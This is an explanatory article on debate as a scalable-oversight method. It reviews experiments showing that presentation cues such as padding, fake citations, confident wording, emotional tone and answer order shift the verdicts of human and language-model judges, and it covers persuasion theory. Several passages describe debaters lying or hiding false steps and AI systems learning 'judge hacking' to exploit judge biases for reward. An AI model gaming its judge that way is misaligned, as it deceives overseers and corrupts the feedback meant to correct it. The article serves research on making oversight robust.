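# Presentation features that sway human and language-model judges independently of correctness

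## What does a debate judge decide, and what counts as presentation?

Debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can keep giving accurate feedback to AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question that the judge could not check unaided. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and chooses between them. The choice is useful only to the extent that it tracks which answer is correct, but people and language models also respond to an argument's length, its layout, how sure it sounds and whether it came first.

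### The proposal and its premise

People can train a system to do a task they cannot perform themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip, if they can still grade the result. This becomes difficult when a flaw in the result is too subtle for them to see. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a game in which a second system can point out the flaw, the first can answer that it is not a flaw, and so on.

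Both agents see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favours Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, and nobody listed every consideration for and against either place. If both agents argue as well as possible, this single line of argument represents the whole tree of possible arguments, since either agent would have steered toward any branch that favoured it.

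Irving and colleagues formalized debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm. Working alone, such an algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check a proposed solution, it can solve those in NP. If it judges a long debate between perfect players, it can solve those in PSPACE, which include perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. The theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, so the judge makes no mistakes when it checks the final step. Human judges can't be chosen this way, so presentation can sway them when they make that check.

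With real judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They called the claim an empirical matter, and their only experiment tested it without language. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest. When the lying program had to name its false digit at the start, the classifier was 88.9% accurate after six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. Tone and length could not influence this judge, but it still made systematic errors, which the programs found by searching for ways to win. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules allowed the programs to reveal only nonzero pixels.

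The premise can also fail for reasons unrelated to presentation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that the opponent can only guess where it is and cannot show it to the judge. In a failure of presentation, the opponent identifies the false step, but the judge sides with the liar anyway. Irving and colleagues foresaw one way this could happen. Under their rules, exposing one misleading point should be enough to beat an opponent who has made several, but they feared that a judge who had heard one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one might go on believing the first after the other side had refuted the second.

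A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) generalised this worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that debate acts as an amplifier. Strong judges can follow arguments they could never have devised, and can drop a bias once a debater points it out. Judges who are happy to accept statements that reinforce their bias could reach more biased verdicts than they would have alone, and the best debater for such judges might be malicious. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to help above some threshold of judging ability and harm below it, but warned that this was only an intuition and that the threshold could differ between questions. They also stressed that debaters are not a random sample, because training selects those that have learned either to help the judge or to exploit him. One of their examples of misleading behaviour is a system that learns to put policy arguments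 in coded racial language because they sound more convincing. Among the questions they wanted social scientists to answer was whether people judge better when debaters must keep to calm, factual statements, though they thought it possible that strong emotion would help.

### Verdicts, baselines and rewards

The judge's decision takes different forms in different experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges were people who had not read the short story under discussion. They gave a probability for each of two answers and could accept a small penalty for another round. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages that the software verified as genuine. This arrangement, called information asymmetry, gives debaters more knowledge than the judge in place of better reasoning, so researchers can study oversight without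 a superhuman system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge decided only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often the judge reached them.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for that count. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount in either protocol. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which people rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they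 rank highly. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the model to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by instructing the expert to mislead the judge when the assigned answer is wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspected that an expert who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat, so they added direct question-answering, in which the judge gets no help, and open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also compared judges' beliefs before and after the debate. An accuracy gain, meaning the judge's accuracy with debate minus accuracy in a baseline, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

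Most of what researchers know about language models as judges comes from pairwise judging, which is simpler than debate. The model receives an instruction, a question and two answers, and returns the answer it prefers. The alternative is scoring, where it gives one answer a number. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mostly used the pairwise form because scores given without a reference answer shift easily with context. A debate judge also chooses between two texts, but debaters write in reply to each other, so one can tell the judge that the other's citation does not exist or that its extra paragraphs contain nothing new. An effect found in pairwise judging therefore gives a first guess at the effect in a debate, which could be smaller if the opponent's warning works.

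In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language-model judge's verdict is also the reward used to train the next version of the system. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the system that wrote the solution, it receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25. A stylistic habit that wins a system one extra vote in eight therefore raises its reward by 0.125, whether or not the system is right. AI systems may then learn to exploit the biases on which a judge relies, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking.

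### Presentation features

A presentation feature, or cue, is a property of how an argument is delivered that can change while its claims, evidence and reasoning stay the same. Eight cues matter most for debate.

| Feature | What changes while the content stays |
|---|---|
| Length | The same claims take up more words |
| Layout | Headings, bullet points or bold type appear |
| Confidence | The wording sounds more or less sure |
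| Fluency | The sentences become easier or harder to read |
| Authority cues | A name, credential or reference appears beside a claim |
| Jargon | Technical terms replace plain ones |
| Emotional tone | The wording becomes cheerful, sad, angry or fearful |
| Speaking order | The same two arguments swap places |

Ye and colleagues illustrate several presentation features with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) adapts their example. In that version, the wrong answer gains length from the opening "As we all know, in mathematics", authority from a reference to an algorithms textbook by one R. Patel, and emotion from a lament about the cruelty of reality, none of which affects which number is larger.

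Speaking order is the only feature in the table that a debater doesn't choose. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) planted cues in debates about detective stories, and they therefore treated order as part of the debate's design. Irving and colleagues had already proposed that the two agents speak simultaneously, or debate twice with the order reversed.

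A judge can have good reason to attend to such cues, since some of them carry information when the debaters are human. A liar may take longer to answer, or may give himself away by his tone of voice. Irving and Askell wanted experiments to screen out these tells, because they could help an honest human debater win, and an AI system arguing for a falsehood might not show them.

Several common manipulations are hard to classify as either style or content. A writer can lengthen an argument with padding or with another reason. The verbosity condition of Liu and colleagues adds a supporting reason, so a judge who moves toward the longer argument may be responding to that reason rather than to the length. Logical fallacies are more clearly content, because they change the reasoning itself. Ye and colleagues classify a judge's failure to notice a fallacy as a matter of meaning, unlike a preference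 for length or tone. Lukassen and colleagues reverse the scoring for their fallacy test, because it breaks the reasoning of the better answer. The other answer is then better, so a judge who changes the verdict is correct.

A real citation that the judge can open is evidence, while an invented one only makes a claim look supported. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the certified quotations were the only facts the judge could be sure of. A judge who ignored all citations to avoid being fooled would lose that evidence too. Confidence is also partly content, since "almost certainly" and "perhaps" make different claims about probability. Irving and colleagues suggested that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

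### Shift, flips and accuracy

Experimenters report the effect of a cue in three ways that are easy to mistake for one another.

The verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picks the side that carries the cue. Liu and colleagues put the cue on side A in some debates and on side B in others, to separate its effect from any general preference the judge has for side A. If p_A is the probability that the judge picks A when A carries the cue, and p_B the probability that the judge picks A when B carries it, the shift is (p_A − p_B)/2. A judge who picks A 60% of the time when A carries the cue and 40% of the time when B does has a shift of 10 points.

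The share of verdicts flipped is the percentage that change in either direction when the experimenter adds the cue. If 15 verdicts in 100 move toward the cue and 5 move away from it, the flipped share is 20%, while the shift is 10 points. A judge who rewards padding in half of all cases and punishes it in the other half could have a large flipped share and no shift. Language models sometimes change their verdict when they receive the identical prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract those changes and call the remainder the excess. If 12 verdicts in 100 change with the cue and 5 change on repetition, the excess is 7 points. They call the effect a bias only when the lower end of the excess's 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

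Counting flipped verdicts can also miss an effect. If a judge's votes for a debater fall from eight of eight to six of eight, the majority verdict stays the same, but a debater trained on vote share loses a quarter of its reward.

Change in accuracy is the difference between how often the judge is right with the cue and without it, and it depends on how often the cue is on the correct side. Suppose a judge is right in 70 debates out of 100 without the cue, and the cue moves 10 verdicts in 100 toward the side that has it. The judge is then right 80 times if the cue is always on the correct side and 60 times if it is always on the wrong side. If the cue is on each side equally often, accuracy stays at 70, and if it is on the wrong side in four debates out of five, accuracy falls to 64. For a shift of s percentage points and a cue that is on the correct side in a fraction q of debates, accuracy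 changes by s × (2q − 1) points.

The formula assumes that the cue is equally strong on both sides, which cannot be true of a judge who is nearly always right. A judge who is right 95 times in 100 can gain at most 5 points of accuracy when a cue favors the correct side but can lose 10 when the same cue favors the wrong side, so even an evenly placed cue lowers accuracy by at least 2.5 points. A bias can also make a judge look more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues noticed that the data Ye and colleagues had built always put the better answer first, so a judge who simply preferred first answers would have looked accurate. They shuffled the order before running their own tests.

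The shift matters for a system in training even when accuracy does not change. In the evenly balanced example, the judge is right in 70 of 100 debates with or without the cue, but a debater wins 10 more debates in 100 by using it, whichever answer it defends. Training on those verdicts therefore rewards the cue. If both debaters learn to use it equally, their advantages may cancel. If the debater with the weaker case uses it more, q drops below one half and accuracy falls.

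## How can an experiment change an argument's style and keep its content?

A verdict shift measures the effect of a cue only if the rest of the argument stays the same, which is rarely true in ordinary collections of verdicts. Suppose a judge has ruled on a thousand debates and the longer argument won 600 of them. Debaters with a strong case often have more to say, so the longer arguments may have won on their evidence. A researcher could regress the verdict on length, estimating how much the chance of winning rises with each extra hundred words, and adjust for measured features such as the number of quotations. But the regression can't adjust for the quality of the reasoning, which the judge ought to reward, because nobody has measured it.

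Lukassen and colleagues chose which cue to add to each prompt, so they could attribute changed verdicts to it. The lengths of the original answers came with the questions, so for length they claimed only an association. Across eight models, the odds that a cue would change a verdict hardly varied with how much longer one answer was than the other (odds ratio 0.95 per unit of log length ratio, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). But when the researchers padded the better answer with redundant sentences, the same models changed between 2 and 14 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

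### Rewriting one answer

A counterfactual rewrite changes an answer's presentation on purpose, for example by padding it. Researchers start with a question and two answers, one of which they know to be better, and ask a judge for a verdict. They then add the padding or other cue to one answer, leave the other alone, and ask the same judge again. The question, the judge and the other answer stay the same, so they cannot explain a new verdict. Repeating this over several hundred pairs shows how many verdicts change.

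Ye and colleagues used this approach in their benchmark CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). In one question, a pen costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book, and the task is to find the price of the pen. The better answer works it out in plain sentences. The worse one also gets $1, but it uses slang and calls the reader "dude". To test the effect of length, Ye and colleagues had the language model GPT-4-Turbo expand the worse answer, with instructions to add relevant but redundant phrases, introduce no new information and keep the style. If a judge then switches from the plain answer to the slangy one, it has responded to the padding or to something else that changed with it.

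Most of CALM's tests draw on two sets of questions. The fact-related set has 533 mathematics and science problems, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to each. The alignment set has 439 questions from five public collections, on topics from programming to role play, and each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the cues that depend on an answer's wording, namely padding, broken reasoning, emotional tone and invented citations. Fixed templates produced the others, for example by swapping the two answers or appending the claim that 90% of people prefer Assistant B.

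Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's twelve tests on models available in October 2026. They left out three that concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, and added three of their own. Of their 15 judges, seven were ordinary language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and the 972 original prompts twice. The researchers told every judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, so any effect of those cues occurred despite this instruction.

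### Separating the cue from chance

The researchers sent the judge each original prompt twice to measure how often its verdict changes through repetition alone. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of prompts on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. The robustness rate, RR, is the share on which it keeps its original verdict after the prompt is altered. The excess, E = CR − RR, is the rate of verdict changes beyond what repetition alone produces.

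Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe, had a CR of 0.98 on the alignment set and an RR of 0.87 when the worse answer carried a fake citation. It therefore changed 13 verdicts in 100 with the citation and 2 in 100 without it, a difference of 11. Lukassen and colleagues report a difference of 12 (confidence interval 8 to 17) because they compute CR separately for the 150 questions in the citation test.

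Ye and colleagues reported robustness (RR) and consistency but did not subtract one from the other. Doing so can change which judge looks better. Typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance. The median typed model looks more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when compared by RR alone, but in three when compared by the excess.

The excess can understate the effect of a cue but not overstate it, provided that chance changes verdicts as often on altered prompts as on repeated ones. Suppose the cue alone would change a share q of verdicts and chance alone would change a share r, independently of each other. With only two possible verdicts, a second change undoes the first, so the judge ends up with a new verdict only if exactly one of the two acts:

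1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

Let q be the share of verdicts the cue itself changes, and r = 1 − CR the share that change on repetition. If the cue and chance act independently, subtracting r from the share of verdicts that change with the cue leaves E = q(1 − 2r). Suppose chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the cue changes 20. Chance then undoes 2 of those 20 changes and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 verdicts change with the cue. Subtracting the 10 that change on repetition leaves an excess of 16, which is less than the true effect of 20. If the cue and chance are not independent, E = q − 2s, where s is the share of prompts on which both act, and E still cannot exceed q.

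Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same question twice, and subtracting these from the changes caused by swapping the answers makes noisy judges hard to compare with steady ones. Clef, a typed decision model built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, changed 13.9% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and Qwen changed 14.8%, a difference well within chance. But Qwen also changes about 9% of its verdicts on repetition, so the subtraction leaves 14 percentage points for Clef and 6 for Qwen. Qwen may really be less sensitive to order, or chance and order may both act on the same evenly matched pairs, in which case the subtraction hides part of the effect.

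Statistical significance is a weak filter here, because even a few changed verdicts are significant if a judge nearly always gives the same verdict when rerun. Of the 88 combinations of a typed model and a test in which the verdict should not change, 81 showed a significant excess of changed verdicts, but only 43 exceeded the 5-point margin of Lukassen and colleagues.

The size of an effect also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. In all but two of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues pooled, the typed models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed confident verdicts too. A benchmark of lopsided pairs will therefore show smaller effects than one of close pairs, and its percentages apply to debates only if the debates are about as close.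 Under fake citations, swapped order, claimed majorities and emotional tone, the median typed model also kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts.

### Which answer carries the cue

CALM pads the worse answer, and in its published examples the citations are there too. This placement reveals a bias toward padding or citations, because a judge with that bias shifts toward the worse answer. But a judge who distrusts these features shifts toward the better answer and so looks more accurate.

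Lukassen and colleagues therefore put citations and padding on each answer in turn. The median typed model chose the better answer 66% of the time with no citation, 81% with a fake citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. The models were avoiding the citation in both versions, so an experimenter who put citations only on the worse answer would wrongly conclude that fake citations make judges 15 points more accurate. If citations appeared on each side equally often, accuracy would be about 61%, slightly lower than with no citations.

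The same problem is easier to miss with padding. Without padding, the median 2026 language model picked the better of two answers 97% of the time. Padding the worse answer made it less attractive, but accuracy had little room to improve and rose only to 98%. Padding the better answer lowered accuracy to 85%. The original test padded only the worse answer, so it would have led researchers to conclude that these judges do not respond to length. One placement is enough for a claimed majority or the name of a famous model, since these can only favor the answer they support.

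A further control checks whether adding any text at all changes a judge's verdict. CALM appends notes saying, for example, that one assistant is female or a refugee. Lukassen and colleagues added a note saying that the assistant is a software engineer, which should not matter to the judge. The median excess for the typed models was 3 in 100 with the identity notes and 4 in 100 with the software engineer note, so the small effect that might have looked like prejudice came from the extra sentence itself.

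### A second battery

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests 12 biases with 4,504 pairs of answers, built from pairs that people had already ranked. For style cues, the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash added the cue to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one, changing as little else as possible. Except in the length test, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not distort the results for other cues.

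JudgeBiasBench covers some presentation features that CALM does not. Neither benchmark isolates fluency.

| Presentation feature | CALM tests, as rerun in 2026 | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding on either answer | Longer wording |
| Layout | None | Attractive formatting |
| Confidence | None | Strong assertion in place of hedging |
| Fluency | None | None |
| Authority cues | Fake citations on either answer; names of strong and weak models | Citations and authoritative references |
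| Jargon | None | Added figures and technical terms |
| Emotional tone | Four tones on either answer | Emotional wording |
| Speaking order | Answers swap places | Answers swap places |

Zhou and colleagues also separate bias from error. They argue that a judge who overlooks a false step in a proof lacks skill and has not been swayed by anything irrelevant, so they leave out CALM's test of broken reasoning. Their measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

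They do not send the original prompts twice, so the sensitivity rate includes changes that would have happened anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 10.2%, as 384 of its 3,777 correct verdicts became wrong. But 291 of its wrong verdicts became right, so its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 35.2%, with 1,087 verdicts going wrong and 118 going right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes mostly offset each other, as they would if they came from chance or a bias against some cues.

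Adding the cue to one answer and removing it from the other makes the contrast as large as possible. But every pair then has the cue on the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes the cue will look robust, as in the original CALM tests. If a verdict changes, the experimenter also cannot tell which edit caused the change.

Zhou and colleagues check their rewrites with a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and discard any pair in which it no longer prefers the answer that people preferred. Of the 500 pairs they sampled for each bias, 397 survived for emotional tone and 291 for length. The filter removes pairs in which the rewriter accidentally made the worse answer better, but it probably removes others too, because if the cue sways Gemini-2.5-Pro, the filter discards the pairs on which the cue works best. It also favours pairs with an obvious winner. Without any cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the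 better answer 74% of the time on the unfiltered pairs of the claimed-majority test, compared with 79% to 95% on the filtered sets. Since close verdicts change most easily, the filtered tests may understate the effects.

### What else a rewrite changes

In CALM's fact-related set, the worse answer is also correct, because GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to make it unclear and incoherent but factually right. Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional rewrite of the better answer lowered the accuracy of a typical typed model from 99% to 42%, but accuracy here means choosing the clearer of two correct solutions. In a debate, by contrast, one side defends a wrong answer, so the judge can also use the error to decide. The alignment set has a different weakness: some of its rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. This distorts measures of accuracy but not RR, which compares the judge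 only with itself.

An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, and clarity is what separates the two answers in each pair of the fact-related set. GPT-4-Turbo's angry version of one solution begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges were instructed to consider helpfulness, and sneering at the reader makes an answer less helpful, so a judge that marked it down was arguably following its instructions. In the tone test, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 language models changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. This gives some reason to suspect that the rewrites that changed most verdicts damaged more than the tone, though those pairs may instead be hard for any model. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only human judgments of the same pairs could settle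 which explanation is right.

Changing one cue can also change another. The better answer to the pen question ends "Therefore, the pen costs $1." After padding, it ends "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." The padded answer is both longer and more confident, so a judge may be responding to either change. Some invented citations are too odd to stand in for real ones. In one, Nelson Mandela explains in 1994 that the last step in a young bird's development is to leave the nest. A judge who trusts an answer less after reading that is probably right to do so. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the citations in CALM's released file belonged to other answers, so they had to generate new ones.

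Small surface errors can also move verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a passage took the side of one of two people or of neither, in situations that invite a stereotype. They then repeated the test with typos in roughly three words in ten. Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to taking a side and only 2 the other way. For the much stronger GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. Llama's settings made its output deterministic, so none of its changes came from random variation between runs. The experiment concerns stereotypes rather than a preference for one style of argument, and nobody checked by hand that the passages kept their meaning. It still shows that a rewriter that introduces or corrects small mistakes could shift verdicts consistently for reasons unrelated to the intended cue.

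### Checking the rewriter

One remedy is to send both versions of a text through the rewriter. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, credit Reber and colleagues (2024) with a correction of this kind. It is part of RATE, a method for estimating how much an attribute of an answer affects its score from a reward model, which gives each answer a single number.

Suppose an answer with a cheerful tone scores 7, and the tone accounts for 1 point of that. The rewriter also polishes the grammar of any text it handles, which adds half a point the first time. Removing the tone gives a score of 6.5, so the tone seems to add only half a point. If the rewriter then puts the tone back, the new version scores 7.5. Both rewritten versions have the polished grammar, so the 1-point difference between them is the true effect of the tone.

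Rewriting an answer twice removes only the side effects that occur in every rewrite. If making an answer angry also makes it unclear, and making it calm again restores the clarity, clarity still changes with tone. People have to read the texts to detect this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had people evaluate their length and tone rewrites, and the rated quality held up. But the longer versions added only a few explanatory phrases, so this result does not show that heavier rewrites, such as CALM's, also preserve quality.

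Four of the seven cues that Xu and colleagues tested can be added without rewriting the answer, such as a label naming the model that supposedly wrote it or a note about what other reviewers thought. Among the presentation features that matter for debate, speaking order and some authority cues can also be changed this way, but length, fluency and tone are properties of the wording, so changing them requires a rewrite.

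Adding a feature can also change a score as expected when removing it does not. He and colleagues add a feature to the answer that a reward model scored lower and remove it from the answer that the model scored higher. They accept the feature as an explanation only if the first score rises and the second falls. For one reward model, adding features proposed by GPT-4o raised the score in 46% of cases, but only 36% passed both tests.

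Xu and colleagues changed the judge's internal activations instead of the text. In three open models, they found the direction in which the activations shifted when an answer carried a cue. Pushing the activations in that direction while the model read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and pushing them the opposite way while it read an altered answer restored the original score. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the judge responds to something systematic in the altered texts. For the rewritten cues, though, the direction comes from the rewriter's output, so it may also reflect other changes the rewriter tends to make.

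Debates add a difficulty because each debater replies to the other. If a researcher rewrites the first speech after the debate is over, the second speaker may quote a phrase that is no longer there or fail to criticize padding that was added later. Rewriting only the last speech avoids this problem but gives the opponent no chance to point out the manipulation. If the opponent writes a new reply to the rewritten speech, its arguments may change, and the researcher can no longer say that only the style changed.

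## When do people judge by surface features, and do language models do the same?

Padding or a friendlier tone should rarely change the verdict of a judge who weighs every claim, but might often sway one who skims. Social psychologists took up this difference around 1980, after decades of experiments in which a speaker's expertise or charm changed opinions in some cases but not others. Two theories explain the inconsistency by how hard the audience was thinking.

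### Two ways of being persuaded

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking about the content of a message by comparing its claims with what one already knows, looking for gaps and weighing the reasons. People who do this take the central route, and the arguments change their minds only if they hold up. People who do little of it take the peripheral route. According to Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, these people have not considered the pros and cons themselves. They respond to pleasant or unpleasant cues that accompany the message, or make a simple inference, such as that an expert is probably right. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere between them.

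Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing resembles the central route. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule of thumb, such as "people I like are usually right", without studying the message. This is narrower than the peripheral route, which also includes mere association, as when pleasant music makes a product more appealing. Later versions of the theory stress that people can do both at once, so a rule of thumb may affect how they interpret the arguments.

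In Chaiken's first experiment, participants read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. These involved participants were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. The other, uninvolved participants were more persuaded by the likable communicator, and the number of arguments made no difference. In a second experiment, uninvolved participants were clearly more persuaded by one argument from a likable person than by five from an unlikable one, while involved participants were slightly more persuaded by the five arguments.

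How much a person thinks depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the outcome affects the person, or when they will have to defend their opinion. Ability depends on knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. A judge who would lose a month's pay for a wrong verdict on quantum chemistry may try very hard but lack the knowledge to check the arguments. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985), people who could recall a good deal about a topic apparently used this knowledge to criticize a message they disagreed with, and their opinions hardly changed. People who could recall little seemed to rely more on external cues and changed their minds more readily.

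In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature can play different roles. A citation, for example, is part of the argument if a debate judge can open the source, and otherwise a peripheral cue. It can also make the judge think harder, because a claim from a respected journal seems worth reading closely.

An experimenter can separate some of these roles by adding the same citation to strong and weak arguments. If the citation works as a cue, both kinds should become more persuasive. If it makes the judge read more closely, strong arguments should become more persuasive and weak ones less so. In a test that pooled strong and weak arguments, those opposite effects could cancel out.

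### The 1981 experiment

The best-known test of the two routes is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded message arguing that all seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, a proposal that students tend to dislike. The researchers varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

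| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance | The exam would begin the next year | It would begin in ten years |
| Argument quality | Data, such as a rise in test scores at universities with the exam | Opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who took one and did well |
| Source expertise | A commission led by a Princeton professor | A class at a local high school |

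The students then rated how much they agreed with the proposal. Those whom the exam would affect based their ratings mainly on the quality of the arguments, while those who would leave before it began based theirs mainly on who had written the report. An average over all the students would have shown that both arguments and expertise matter, but not that they matter to different people. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with an advertisement for an invented product. Readers who expected to soon choose such a product responded to the quality of the advertisement's claims, and the others to whether a celebrity endorsed the product.

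These experiments differ from debate because the students rated a policy, which has no correct answer, and nobody replied to the message. The researchers also varied only the students' motivation, not their ability to follow the arguments, which were easy for all of them. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* reports two experiments closer to debate, in which participants watched a conversation between two people, one of whom was more visually prominent. Involved observers attended to the arguments whichever speaker stood out, while less involved observers gave "top of the head" ratings. But visual prominence has little to do with what was said, and a cue such as confident wording may be harder to set aside because it is part of the argument.

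### Objections to the two routes

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argued that cues and arguments persuade in the same way. Someone can conclude that an exam is a good idea because an expert supports it and experts are usually right, or because it raised test scores and higher scores are good. They noted that experimenters had usually described the source in a line or two before a much longer message, which made the source information easier to take in. When they made the description of the source long and complicated, it influenced involved participants more than uninvolved ones. When they made the arguments short and put them first, the arguments influenced uninvolved participants too.

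Petty, Wheeler and Bizer (1999) replied to the single-process view in *Is There One Persuasion Process or More?* They argued that the elaboration likelihood model had never confined information about the source to the peripheral route, and that some influences, such as liking something because it is familiar, involve no inference from evidence. Both sides can agree that a judge with little motivation or ability uses whatever information takes the least effort. On the single-process view, that could be a short false argument as easily as a credential, so a debate protocol that removed every credential would still leave a tired judge open to error.

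Another objection is that the definition of a strong argument is circular. In a pretest, Petty and Cacioppo had people read candidate arguments carefully and list their thoughts, then classified the arguments that produced mostly favorable thoughts as strong. It is no surprise that arguments chosen this way persuade careful readers. The 1981 experiment avoids part of this problem, because the pretest did not guarantee that argument quality would matter less, and expertise more, to students whom the exam would not affect.

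The objection still matters for debate, because an argument can pass the pretest and be false. A judge who ignores tone, length and credentials and thinks carefully about the content may still accept a plausible argument for the wrong answer. The theories therefore predict when presentation will sway a judge, but not whether the judge will be right, which also depends on the judge's knowledge and the opponent's skill.

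The evidence on involvement is also more mixed than the 1981 result. In their meta-analysis *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) found that the effect depends on the kind of involvement. When a topic affected an outcome that people wanted, such as graduating, involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments and, less consistently, less persuaded by weak ones. When the topic touched their values, involved people were harder to persuade in general. A debate judge who wants to be right should therefore weigh the arguments more evenly than one who wants their political side to win, though both are involved.

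Even wanting a good outcome may not be enough to make people judge fairly. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, says earlier tests of this kind of involvement had "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that such involvement makes people fair-minded only if they have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. Knowledge may therefore let a judge criticize a message without relying on cues, but also give the judge a position to defend.

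### Predictions for a debate judge

The main prediction fits in a simple formula. Let e be how strongly the evidence in a debate favors the correct answer, and let w, between 0 and 1, be how much of that evidence the judge takes in. A cue on the other side pushes the judge the opposite way by an amount c. The judge's leaning toward the correct answer is then

L = we − c

and the judge picks that answer if L is above zero. The cue changes the verdict only if we is positive but smaller than c. Suppose the evidence has strength 2 and the cue 0.5. A careful judge who takes in 90% of the evidence has a leaning of 1.8, which the cue reduces to 1.3, so the verdict stands. A distracted judge who takes in 20% has a leaning of 0.4, which the cue reduces to −0.1, and the wrong side wins.

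Cues should therefore change more verdicts when the question is hard, because the arguments on each side then look about equally good and e is close to zero. They should also change more when little depends on the verdict, because the judge reads less carefully and w is small. When the judge can't check the evidence, w is small because a true quotation and an invented one look alike, so neither can count for much. According to the theories, c may also grow in these conditions, since people look for shortcuts when they can't or won't evaluate the arguments.

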